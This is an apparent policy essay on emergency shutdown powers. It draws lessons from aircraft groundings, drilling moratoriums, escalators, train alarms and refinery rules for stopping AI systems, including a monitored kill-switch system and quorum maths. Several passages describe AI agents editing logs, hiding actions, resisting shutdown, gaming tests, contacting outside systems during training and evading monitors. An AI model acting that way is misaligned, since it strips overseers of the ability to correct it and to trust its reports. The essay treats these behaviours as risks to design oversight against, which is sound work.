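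Fifteen days after Hornbeck sued, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), blocked the moratorium. Judge Martin Feldman found that the companies would probably succeed in showing that it was arbitrary. Under American administrative law, a judge may not replace an agency's judgement with his own, but the agency must explain how the facts led to its choice. Feldman found several faults in Interior's explanation:

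- *The expert support was misleading.* Interior's report stated that seven experts had reviewed its recommendations. Five of them said publicly that they did not agree with a blanket moratorium, which someone had added after their final review.
- *The depth limit had no explanation.* The experts' draft covered exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, but the order applied from 500 feet, a figure that appeared nowhere in the report.
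- *The report did not assess the other rigs.* It contained no analysis of the danger from the 33 rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion.
- *Interior had not considered a narrower stop.* It could, for example, have suspended each rig until it complied with new safety rules.

Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, argued in its *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why. The FAA took a similar step nine years later when it grounded the MAX. But the MAX aircraft were nearly identical, while the rigs belonged to different companies and had different crews, equipment and safety records.

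Interior had some evidence of a wider problem. One study in the court record tested shear rams, the blades meant to cut the pipe and seal a well during a blowout, and found that they failed on three of six rigs. A follow-up found a failure rate of 7.5 per cent across 214 pipe samples. Feldman could not see how either result supported a limit of 500 feet. His criticism of the limit is fair, but the failures still seem relevant to whether other rigs were safe.

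Interior's best argument for a blanket halt was that the BP spill had tied up the available equipment and staff, so a second blowout at any rig, however sound, could have met almost no response. Judge Feldman called Interior's statement about its stretched resources a "disturbing admission". It was, but it was also a good reason to pause every rig until help was available again. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) criticises him for ignoring the emergency and giving little weight to Congress's intent to allow such suspensions. Feldman was right that Interior had explained its order badly, but a broad pause was easier to defend than his ruling suggests.

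### The second moratorium

The ruling did not restart drilling. Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order, and few companies would have wanted to return to a well they might soon have to abandon. On 8 July an appeals court declined to suspend the injunction, because Interior had not shown that drilling was about to resume.

Salazar withdrew the first order on 12 July and issued another. Judge Leslie Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, later described the new moratorium as the same "in scope and substance", with fuller reasons and more evidence. It covered wells based on the type of equipment they used instead of their depth. Salazar said he might lift it early if there was enough progress on drilling safety, containing a runaway well and the capacity to respond to a spill. He lifted it on 12 October, some weeks before it was due to expire.

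Feldman held the government in contempt and later approved an award of about $530,000 to the companies for legal fees and costs. In 2013 the appeals court reversed him, two to one. Southwick explained that the injunction rested only on Interior's failure to give adequate reasons and did not forbid a new moratorium, even an identical one. He added that the case would have been very different if Feldman had ruled that Interior lacked the authority to impose the halt. Judge Jennifer Elrod, dissenting, warned that the decision might encourage litigants to find creative ways around court orders. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal (SCOTUSblog, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Jewell*, 2013).

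Hornbeck's victory had almost no practical value for the company, but the case at least gave everyone affected by the moratorium better reasons for it and a clearer account of what would end it. An AI company that challenges a poorly explained shutdown should expect a similar result, since officials can usually write a better explanation. A ruling that officials lacked authority, which Legion sought in June 2026, would have been harder for the government to overcome.

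### What the moratorium cost

Estimates of the jobs lost to the moratorium range from 8,000 to 60,000. The government's inter-agency report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), forecast a mostly temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs and a $1.8 billion fall in spending by drilling operators. Most of the rig operators interviewed for the report had kept their crews. In Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, only 820 people then receiving unemployment benefits had attributed their claims to the moratorium.

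Industry estimates were less consistent. The American Energy Alliance, an advocacy group, commissioned Mason's first forecast, *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010), published in July. It put the losses at 8,000 jobs and $2.1 billion, according to The Hayride's *Author estimates economic after-effects could be worse*. By September Mason had raised his estimate to 19,536 jobs, a figure that API, the oil industry's trade body, publicised in *New Study* (2010).

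The September figures differ largely because of one assumption. Economists estimate wider job losses by applying a multiplier to the fall in spending. Knowledge Problem's *Estimating Job Losses Due to the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* points out that the government assumed an effect only 40 to 60 per cent as large as the standard multiplier gives. Without that reduction, its estimate would have been nearly 20,000 lost jobs, close to Mason's. The government had some reason to reduce the effect, because companies were keeping their workers, but it conceded that it did not know the right amount.

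The figure of about 60,000 comes from a 2018 law journal article by Amanda Hale, which Perez cites. It is hard to attribute this figure to the moratorium alone, since fewer than 10,000 people worked on the affected rigs. The spill itself disrupted the region, and new safety rules slowed drilling permits after the halt ended. Some companies called those rules a "de facto moratorium", according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. A halt can impose costs long after officials lift it, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

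### How far one official may go alone

The head of the FAA can single-handedly order a national fleet grounded, but many officials who deal with dangers on site have much less power. Perez explains that a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger may only warn the employer and employees and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a district court for an order. The inspector cannot close the plant, whatever right the workers have to refuse the job.

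Under the federal mine safety statute, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must immediately order people out of the affected area, and they must stay out until an inspector determines that the danger has gone. The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency issue its own emergency order when going to court is not practicable, but the order lasts for up to 60 days.

These differences are partly historical accidents, but they also make some practical sense. A mine inspector deals with a familiar kind of hazard in a limited area, so a mistaken stop order usually affects only one operator. A workplace inspector may cover both bakeries and chemical plants, so a judge provides a check on a less specialised decision. The FAA's power is harder to justify on these grounds because a mistake can ground hundreds of aircraft. Its justification depends on the agency's expertise and on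 how quickly a common design fault can kill.

An AI law could set stricter approval rules for more disruptive interventions. If a vendor's AI agents cancelled insulin orders and edited their logs, a duty officer at the regulator might be allowed to suspend the vendor's account for 24 hours. Only the head of the agency could withdraw the underlying model from all its customers, and a court would have to confirm that decision within a few days. The regulator could then act fast enough to protect patients without giving every duty officer the power to shut down a national service.

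### Safeguards for an official stop

Both cases contain most of the safeguards that an official shutdown power needs, though neither has them all.

| Safeguard | 737 MAX grounding | Drilling moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Defined danger | An emergency related to air safety | A threat of serious, irreparable or immediate harm |
| Written reasons | Brief, and specific to the two crashes | Inadequate in May, fuller in July |
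| Time limit | None | Six months |
| Prompt review | A petition to an appeals court within 60 days | A ruling 15 days after the companies sued |
| Safe manner of stopping | Complete the flight, then stay on the ground | Drill to the next safe point, then secure the well |
| Conditions for restart | An approved repair, training and maintenance | Progress on drilling safety, containment and spill response |
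| Compensation from the government | None in the order | None in the order |

A time limit on a shutdown order forces officials to reconsider it, while conditions for restart prevent a dangerous system from returning just because a date has arrived. An AI shutdown order could use both. It would lapse after 60 days unless the regulator renewed it with new reasons, and it would end sooner if the developer proved that it had repaired the system.

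How a regulator stops a system can matter as much as the decision to stop it. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes to hold it. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut the locomotive down, following the railway's instructions. According to Perez, nothing then supplied the air brakes, and they slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. The hospital's agent also orders antibiotics, so before ordering a full shutdown, a regulator should find out, if time allows, who will take over that work.

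Compensation is the weakest part of both cases. The MAX grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*, although that figure includes the consequences of a fault in Boeing's own product. Hornbeck, whose supply ships had not caused the spill, lost business and could not keep the award for its legal costs. American law lets people sue the federal government for some kinds of negligence, but generally not over decisions that involve policy discretion, and most emergency stops would probably count as such decisions.

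Paying for every mistaken stop could make officials too reluctant to order one, particularly if the money came from their own agency's budget. But it is unfair to leave all the losses with customers who had no control over the danger. Mining law offers a limited compromise. The mine operator must pay idled workers for the rest of their shift, even if a later review finds the order was wrong. After the Gulf spill, BP set up a $100 million charitable fund for rig workers who faced hardship because of the drilling moratorium. Large AI developers could pay into a similar fund before any emergency, so that hospitals could hire temporary staff during a shutdown without first proving who was at fault.

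### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

The MAX is a good comparison for a single AI model that runs behind thousands of products. If the model behind one hospital's agent starts hiding its actions, the same fault may exist in all 300 hospitals, even if only one has noticed. Agents built on different developers' models are more like the drilling rigs. A government that halted all of them because one had escaped would need evidence of a shared weakness, or another reason like the shortage of emergency equipment that Interior cited.

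Software can also be easier to repair than aircraft. Perez cites Tesla's 2023 recall of about two million cars over their Autosteer feature. Tesla sent the cars a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. A developer can update a hosted model in the same way, so a mistaken stop may be brief and do relatively little harm if someone is ready to approve the repair.

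The comparison with aircraft is much weaker for an AI model that someone has copied. Every Boeing 737 MAX has a registration and an operator, and needs a runway. A regulator can ground the whole fleet because it knows where the aircraft are and nobody can build another overnight. An order to an AI developer stops only the copies that the developer controls.

AI agents can also do harm much faster than regulators acted in either case. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, and in that time the agents at the 300 hospitals would handle 180,000 orders. A regulator may need to impose a short suspension on weaker evidence than even the FAA had, then decide within hours whether to extend it.

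Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent may alter its logs or resist a shutdown, so the evidence may be less reliable. Investigators of the Ethiopian crash could check the wreckage against satellite data. Investigators of the insulin cancellations would need records that the agent could not reach, such as the wholesaler's own list of orders.

This problem continues after the repair. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it would at work, so a good result before restart is weaker evidence for a model than for a MAX. A regulator could first allow the repaired agent back at a few hospitals, where pharmacists would check every cancellation and could suspend it again.

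## Emergency stops that anyone may use: escalators, trains and workplaces

Some machines can kill a person before any regulator learns of the danger, so the law lets ordinary people intervene. Anyone near an escalator may stop it, a railway passenger may pull an alarm, and a worker may refuse a task that could kill them. These powers are the closest existing model for letting the public, or every employee of an AI company, stop an AI system. They give people different amounts of control. The escalator button stops the machine at once, while the alarm on a moving train only alerts the driver.

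### The escalator button

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His clothing caught in the moving steps and his shirt tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about a dozen people walked past before someone called the emergency services roughly 18 minutes later. Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, Perez reports. Nobody used the marked stop button until a transit employee halted the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

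The riders had a working button and the right to press it, but did not press it. Bystanders usually do intervene. In a study Perez cites, Richard Philpot and colleagues found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts caught on camera. The two riders who pulled at McCluskey evidently wanted to help, so they may not have known about the button or may not have thought of it.

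The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, then began a campaign to remind riders that the buttons exist. Its statement in The Nightly's *Escalator accident* emphasised that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). This time a rider pressed the stop button within about two minutes, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider was directly ahead of her.

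The campaign may well have helped, but two accidents are too few to prove it. In 2021, without any reminder from that campaign, a passenger found and hit the red button when an escalator at another Boston station suddenly ran backwards, an accident that sent nine people to hospital (CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned*). City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to look for the buttons as they approach an escalator, which is easier than searching for one during an accident.

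Publicizing an escalator's emergency button carries a risk, because an emergency stop is abrupt and can make riders fall. Some escalators have a gentler "glide stop" for routine halts, which slows the steps over about 60 inches. Washington's transit authority at first avoided drawing attention to its emergency buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

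London's railway byelaws forbid stopping an escalator except in an emergency, and offenders can be fined. Such a rule is hard to enforce when anyone could have pressed the button and walked away. When anyone can stop a machine, an injured person may also have nobody to hold responsible. Perez cites a 1997 case in which Maryland's highest court refused to presume that a store was at fault for an accident on its escalator.

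### The passenger alarm

Since 1868, British law has required that railway passengers have a way to contact the crew. On modern carriages, pulling the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform.

The difference makes sense because passengers at a platform can step off, while a train that stops in a tunnel may trap them with the smoke and also holds up the trains behind it. The alarm lets a passenger whose carriage is filling with smoke start the response, and the driver, who knows how far away the next platform is, chooses where to stop.

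This arrangement depends on someone answering the alarm. In August 2013 a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm but could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that fear had spread because the passengers "perceived little or no response" and could see no staff. Much the same happened at Clapham Common in May 2023, when around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers evacuated themselves from a train standing partly in a tunnel.

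An alarm for AI systems could fail in the same way. If the pharmacist reports the cancelled insulin orders and hears nothing, she may conclude that nobody is there and do something riskier, such as disconnecting every ordering terminal in the hospital. The vendor should tell her immediately that someone has received the alarm, and then tell her what that person is doing about it.

Railways have kept the passenger alarm even though people abuse it. Carriages in 1933 carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use, and British railways still fine offenders. The train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

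Railways also used to give a wide range of staff a more forceful way to stop trains. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction had to carry detonators, small charges that exploded under the wheels of an approaching train. A driver who heard one had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. This rule kept drivers cautious when communication broke down, whereas a similar silence at Holland Park led passengers to go onto the track.

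### Workers who refuse or recommend

In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to walk on a mesh screen high above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld the federal rule that protected them.

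Under that rule, an employee who reasonably believes that a task would kill or seriously injure him may refuse it, and his employer may not punish him for refusing. The danger must be too urgent to deal with through the usual complaint to an inspector, and the employee must, where possible, have asked the employer to fix it. The Court noted, however, that the rule does not make the employer pay for the refused work, and that the employee risks dismissal if a court later finds he acted unreasonably. The rule also covers only refusing his own task, so it does not allow him to shut down the factory.

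California gave refinery workers a larger role in shutdowns after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Refinery employers must guarantee every employee the authority to recommend that a unit be partly or completely shut down because of a safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order the shutdown. The rule divides the decision because a refinery holds material under heat and pressure. Operators have to shut a unit down in a set order, since an abrupt halt can release that material.

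Leaving the decision to a qualified person is also risky. In 2014, a toxic chemical, methyl mercaptan, caused high pressure at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. When alarms sounded in the control room, staff blamed a common, long-standing problem with condensed water. The chemical's release killed four workers. Familiarity with the plant seems to have made the wrong explanation more plausible. Under an AI version of the Californian rule, an operator who rejects a recommendation should have to record the reason, so that colleagues can challenge it in time.

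People who have the power to stop something dangerous often don't use it. Perez cites a 2017 study for the Flight Safety Foundation on unstable approaches, such as when an aircraft comes in to land too fast or badly aligned. Airlines require pilots to abandon these landings and go around, but pilots do so only about 3 per cent of the time. They have training, a clear rule and full control of the aircraft, so the remaining obstacle is deciding to go around. Most of the pilots who continue presumably land safely, which may teach crews that they can ignore the rule. The industry has responded with automated warnings that are harder to ignore.

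Pilots may hesitate even when they don't fear punishment, and a worker who expects retaliation has another reason to keep quiet. The effect is hard to measure because nobody records the stops that fear prevents, but the Whirlpool case shows how refusing can hurt a worker. The two men waited more than five years for the Supreme Court's decision, and their colleagues could see the reprimands long before the ruling. Even now, an employee who is punished for a lawful refusal has only 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, and only the department can sue under that statute.

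### When an open stop power works

Letting anyone press an escalator's stop button works because the danger is visible, stopping is usually safe, only one escalator stops, staff can restart it quickly and the law penalises misuse of the button. AI systems meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Escalator | One hospital's ordering agent | A model that serves thousands of companies |
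|---|---|---|---|
| Visible danger | Anyone nearby can see a trapped rider | Pharmacists can see cancelled orders but not an edited log | Most users see only their own requests |
| Safe stop | Usually, though riders may fall | Only if staff can take over the orders | Rarely safe for every customer |
| Local effect | One escalator | One hospital | Every customer |
| Quick restart | Yes, after a check | Yes, if someone understands the fault | Possibly weeks, as with Fable |
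| Penalty for abuse | A fine, if anyone can identify the culprit | Discipline, since the log records who acted | Difficult to impose on anonymous users abroad |

By these tests, the hospital could reasonably let any pharmacist on duty block the agent's cancellations. She can see the cancellations, the agent can still place new orders during the block, and a colleague can lift it in a minute if she is wrong. Letting her withdraw the underlying model would be a mistake, because that would also disconnect 299 other hospitals, as well as customers in industries she knows nothing about.

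Some AI systems raise almost the same safety problem as escalators. Perez describes an agent that controls a connected oven and lets it overheat while the only person present is a child without an account. The child can probably see that something is wrong, and cutting the oven's power would normally be safe, but the system has no mechanical switch the child can use. Manufacturers should fit one to any AI-controlled device that can burn or crush someone, even if the software has its own controls.

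An emergency stop that anyone may use is much less useful against a danger that no single person can see. In another of Perez's scenarios, an assistant with many users drifts beyond its assigned task through steps that each look reasonable. No single user would see a reason to stop it. To detect the drift, someone would have to compare records from many users, and only the developer or an auditor is likely to have them.

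Abuse is also easier online. Each of the 219 people or groups who pulled an alarm on Greater Anglia had to be on a train, but one person with a short program could press a public web button thousands of times from another country, with little risk of a fine. A developer could limit the button to verified users, but then it would no longer be open to anyone present.

The passenger alarm and the Californian rule suit widely used AI models better than the escalator button does. Anyone could raise an alarm, and a qualified person would have to answer within minutes and decide how much to stop. This would make use of the pharmacist's knowledge without giving her control over services she cannot see.

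### Who can stop a model inside an AI company

Inside a company, a wider group could safely hold the power to stop an AI system directly, because staff are trained and the company knows who they are. Until recently, OpenAI relied on staff to pause a job if they could not show within 30 minutes that a monitor's alarm was false. The alarm itself may take up to 30 minutes to reach them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so a dangerous job could run for an hour after detection without anyone breaking the rules.

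A large part of the machinery for the fully autonomous shutdown that OpenAI set as its goal in September arrived on 9 November, when the company announced Control Room, a central system that tracks and stops the models running on its research computers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher's program registers a job, such as a training experiment, and receives an identification number. If the model will act as an agent, the job also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to run.
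2. Each time the program asks the model for output, the software running the model checks that Control Room still authorises the job.
3. To stop the job, someone or something sends Control Room a termination request with that number.
4. Control Room marks the job as stopped and refuses its later requests, so the model produces nothing more for it.

The last step takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions to cope with heavy traffic. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce this delay to zero. The figure excludes the time needed to notice the danger and decide to stop the job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system as built to keep working even when others fail. The system is also designed to fail closed, so if it breaks down, models can't produce output until it recovers. The 1898 railway rule treated silence after a detonator in much the same way.

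ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports that a termination request can come from "a person or monitoring system", so an automated monitor can trigger a stop without waiting for staff to investigate. The monitor is an AI model that watches the one in training. OpenAI credits it with catching the September incident in which a model contacted an outside chatbot during training, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models disconnected from the internet.

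That catch is encouraging, but OpenAI itself reported it, and one success does not show how many incidents the monitor misses. Fortune notes that research, including Anthropic's, has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its motives. A monitor that relies on this reasoning could therefore miss a dangerous job. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

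Control Room also leaves the researcher's program running after the model's output ends, so the program may finish actions that the model has already requested. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models its customers use, so the 35-second limit does not apply to the hospital's agent.

Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors can detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Axios reports that Anthropic's system can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert staff. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Delaying an action is a useful middle course because it gives a person time to decide and does little harm if the alarm is false.

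The phrase "a person" could mean a duty officer or any researcher. There is a good case for including every researcher on the job. Stopping one research job interrupts no hospital, the company can usually start it again, and a login records who acted. A mistaken stop may waste expensive computing time, but the company can bear that loss better than outsiders can bear the results of an escape. If a stop would withdraw a model from customers, however, a researcher's alarm should go to someone who can judge what else would stop.

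### What protects an employee who raises the alarm

Suppose an engineer halts a training run because she thinks the model is hiding its actions, and she turns out to be wrong. Her managers lose several days and a great deal of money. The rule in *Whirlpool* would probably not protect her, because it concerns danger to the employee who refuses the work. She is in no danger herself and is afraid for hospital patients.

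Newer laws protect people who report such a danger. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so a product engineer who discovers the problem by accident might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

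These laws protect the engineer more clearly when she reports a danger than when she stops the run herself. The model keeps running if she reports and waits, but if she stops it first, she may have to argue that the stop was part of her report. Companies could remove this doubt by giving staff written authority to pause specified jobs and promising not to punish anyone who does so in good faith, even if the alarm is false. A promise that covered only correct stops would be nearly useless, because the engineer cannot know in advance whether she is right.

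Automated monitors have a real advantage over staff because the threat of dismissal can't deter them. But managers can raise a monitor's alarm threshold after a few expensive interruptions, which would reduce stops as effectively as reprimanding staff. The company should record such changes and require approval from someone outside the team that runs the model.

### Danger in another company's system

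ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's AI system. ControlAI says it could take hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them to shut the system down. The group contrasts this delay with factory equipment, which has emergency buttons.

Something close to this happened in July, when Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez notes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A button that let Hugging Face switch off OpenAI's models would have been little use during those four days, because Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

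When a developer knows that a competitor's AI system is the source of the danger, requiring the competitor to answer an alarm would be safer than letting the developer stop the system directly. Developers could share an emergency line staffed at all hours. A company receiving a credible warning would have to acknowledge it at once and pause the suspect activity within 30 minutes, unless it could show that the alarm was false. OpenAI already applies that deadline to alarms from its own monitors, so extending it to warnings from verified outsiders would require few new procedures.

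ControlAI also proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months as a drill, with penalties for companies that don't take part. A full shutdown would disrupt many customers, but it would also reveal which of them had no backup. Developers could start with a less disruptive test by calling one another's emergency lines at three in the morning and recording how long it takes to reach someone who can stop a model.

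## False alarms and missed dangers when many people can order a stop

When a developer lets every researcher pause a training job, the researchers are more likely to catch a real danger but also more likely to stop the job by mistake, because only one of them has to be wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises whenever any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Even if all the members care only about the common good, the group will take the action too often.

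One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. The rabbits became the country's most reviled pest. Many other people could have imported rabbits and did not, but one person's misjudgment of the risk was enough to cause the damage.

### Why the most mistaken judgement tends to decide

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, several people each estimate the value of the same action. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. Each person acts if her estimate is above zero. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would act about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per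 cent.

The average of the four estimates would be more reliable than any one of them. Condorcet's jury theorem, which is based on the same idea, shows that the majority of a large group will usually be right if each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. But when any one person can order a stop, the highest estimate decides, and it tends to move further above the truth as the group grows.

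For an emergency shutdown, the action is the stop. Let p be the chance that one holder of the power wrongly orders a stop, and n the number of holders. If their errors are independent, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one false stop is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The inputs in the calculations that follow are invented, since nobody has measured these rates for AI systems. Suppose 100 people can each order a stop, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so whenever something harmless looks odd. The chance of a false stop is then about 63 per cent each time. Under a quorum rule that requires three of them to agree, it is about 8 per cent.

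### What a quorum does to detection

A quorum also makes it harder to stop a system that really is dangerous. Suppose each of ten holders has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of noticing a real danger.

| Holders who must agree | Chance of a stop when nothing is wrong | Chance of a stop when the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.6% | 89% |
| Two | 0.4% | 62% |
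| Three | 0.01% | 32% |
| All ten | Practically zero | About 1 in 10 million |

With a dozen harmless scares a year, the one-person rule would produce at least one false stop in about 70 per cent of years, and the two-person rule in about 5 per cent. The three-person rule nearly eliminates false stops, but it misses two out of three real dangers. If all ten must agree, any one of them can block a justified stop. Bostrom and colleagues call this unilateral spoiling and treat it as a form of the unilateralist's curse in which one person blocks an action instead of taking it. Their examples include the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

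The 32 per cent figure applies only if the holders don't talk to one another. In practice, a pharmacist who notices the cancelled insulin orders can ring two colleagues and show them the log. That could bring the detection rate much closer to 89 per cent, but it takes time and makes the three judgements less independent, because she chooses what her colleagues see.

Shared misinformation can undo most of the protection that a quorum offers. Suppose that half of each holder's false alarms come from a faulty dashboard that misleads all ten at once. Each person is still wrong about 1 per cent of the time, but the chance of a false stop under the three-person rule rises about 44-fold, from 0.01 to 0.5 per cent. Under the one-person rule, the chance falls from 9.6 to about 5.4 per cent because more of the errors happen at the same time.

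Real dangers can go unnoticed for the same reason. If the hospital's agent edits the log that all ten people read, they may all miss the danger, and ten holders are then little better than one. The hospital would do better to choose holders with different sources of information, such as a pharmacist who can see the shelves, a clerk at the wholesaler and an engineer who can see the model's requests.

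### When a stop is worth its cost

A 10 per cent chance of a false stop may be acceptable for a five-minute pause and intolerable for a national shutdown. Let C be the cost of a false stop, H the harm that a justified stop prevents (after subtracting the disruption that the stop itself causes), and q the probability that the system is dangerous. Stopping has an expected benefit of q × H and an expected cost of (1 − q) × C. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which rearranges to:

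q > C / (C + H)

The pharmacist blocks the agent's cancellations for 15 minutes, which costs $200 in staff time if she is wrong and prevents $20,000 of harm if she is right. On average, the pause is worthwhile if the probability that she is right is above 200 / 20,200, or about 1 per cent. If an official instead withdraws the underlying model from every customer for three weeks, a mistake costs $60 million and a justified shutdown prevents $20 million of harm, so the threshold is 60 / 80, or 75 per cent.

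The probability that an alarm is real depends on how common real dangers are. Suppose 100 out of every 10,000 odd events are dangerous. A holder with the error rates above will notice 20 of the dangerous ones and raise false alarms over 99 of the harmless ones, so about 17 per cent of her alarms are real. That is easily enough to justify the short pause but not the long shutdown. If at least three of the ten holders independently raise the alarm, the probability rises to about 97 per cent, which is enough to justify either. A sensible rule for this hospital would therefore let one person pause the agent and require several to shut down the model.

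The weakest input is H, the estimated harm. If the official believes that the model could cause $60 billion of harm, the threshold for the three-week shutdown falls from 75 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any stop. Some AI systems may be that dangerous, so it would be wrong to rule out such estimates, but someone other than the person who wants the shutdown should also make them.

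### Whether a lone holder should hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. People should share their evidence and reasoning if they can. Otherwise, each should imagine that her decision is decisive, which means that everyone else has judged the action to be a mistake.

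Experienced bidders at auctions reason in a similar way. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the auction winner, who may have paid more than every other bidder thought the item was worth. A careful bidder allows for this by bidding less. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, where a typical error in estimating an action's value has size 1, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, each should wait for at least 1.

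If one of the ten holders raises the alarm after the other nine have examined the same event and seen nothing wrong, their silence lowers the probability of danger from 17 per cent to about 3. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* emphasises that people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously, so groups can avoid the curse. That is right in theory, but a company cannot count on 100 employees to make this adjustment correctly in the middle of the night.

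The principle also has a weak historical record. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg themselves concede that past experience does not clearly support it. In an emergency, other people's failure to act is evidence against stopping only if they have looked at the danger. The dozen or so people who walked past Steven McCluskey on the escalator at Davis station had not considered pressing the stop button and decided against it. A pharmacist would be seriously mistaken to count nine sleeping colleagues as nine votes against her. Even if all nine had looked, a 3 per cent chance of danger would still be above the 1 per cent threshold for a short pause. The case for holding back is much stronger when a stop would do a lot of harm than when it would do little.

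### Brief pauses, quorums and qualified operators

California's refinery rule lets any employee recommend a shutdown and a qualified operator order one. A similar rule for the ten holders could work better than any quorum in the table. If the operator correctly accepts nine out of ten real alarms and rejects nine out of ten false ones, the system stops in about 80 per cent of real dangers and 1 per cent of harmless scares. But if the operator mistakes half the real alarms for a familiar fault, the system stops in only about 45 per cent of real dangers. The rule also depends on the operator being available immediately.

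A short pause removes that dependence. The hospital could set one up as follows:

1. Any pharmacist on duty may block the agent's cancellations for 15 minutes.
2. The block automatically alerts two people with the authority to confirm it.
3. If they confirm it, the block continues while engineers investigate. If they reject it, the block ends at once.
4. If neither of them answers, the block lapses after 15 minutes.

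With 100 holders and a dozen harmless scares a year, the hospital should expect seven or eight false pauses annually. Together they would last less than two hours and cost about $1,500, but the same error rate would be disastrous if each mistake led to a three-week shutdown.

Step 4 is the weak point, since it could let a dangerous agent resume just because two people were asleep. An agent that orders medicines would be safer if it resumed in a restricted mode, in which it could place orders but not cancel them until someone had answered. The hospital would also need to stop one person from renewing the pause indefinitely, perhaps by requiring new evidence or a different holder each time. Bostrom and colleagues warn that even when actions are reversible, people who disagree may keep undoing one another's decisions at great expense.

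A mistaken pause does little harm only if the system can pause safely. An agent that adjusts insulin doses may need a nurse to take over before anyone stops it. Stopping such an agent by mistake could do more harm, so ordering a stop requires more evidence.

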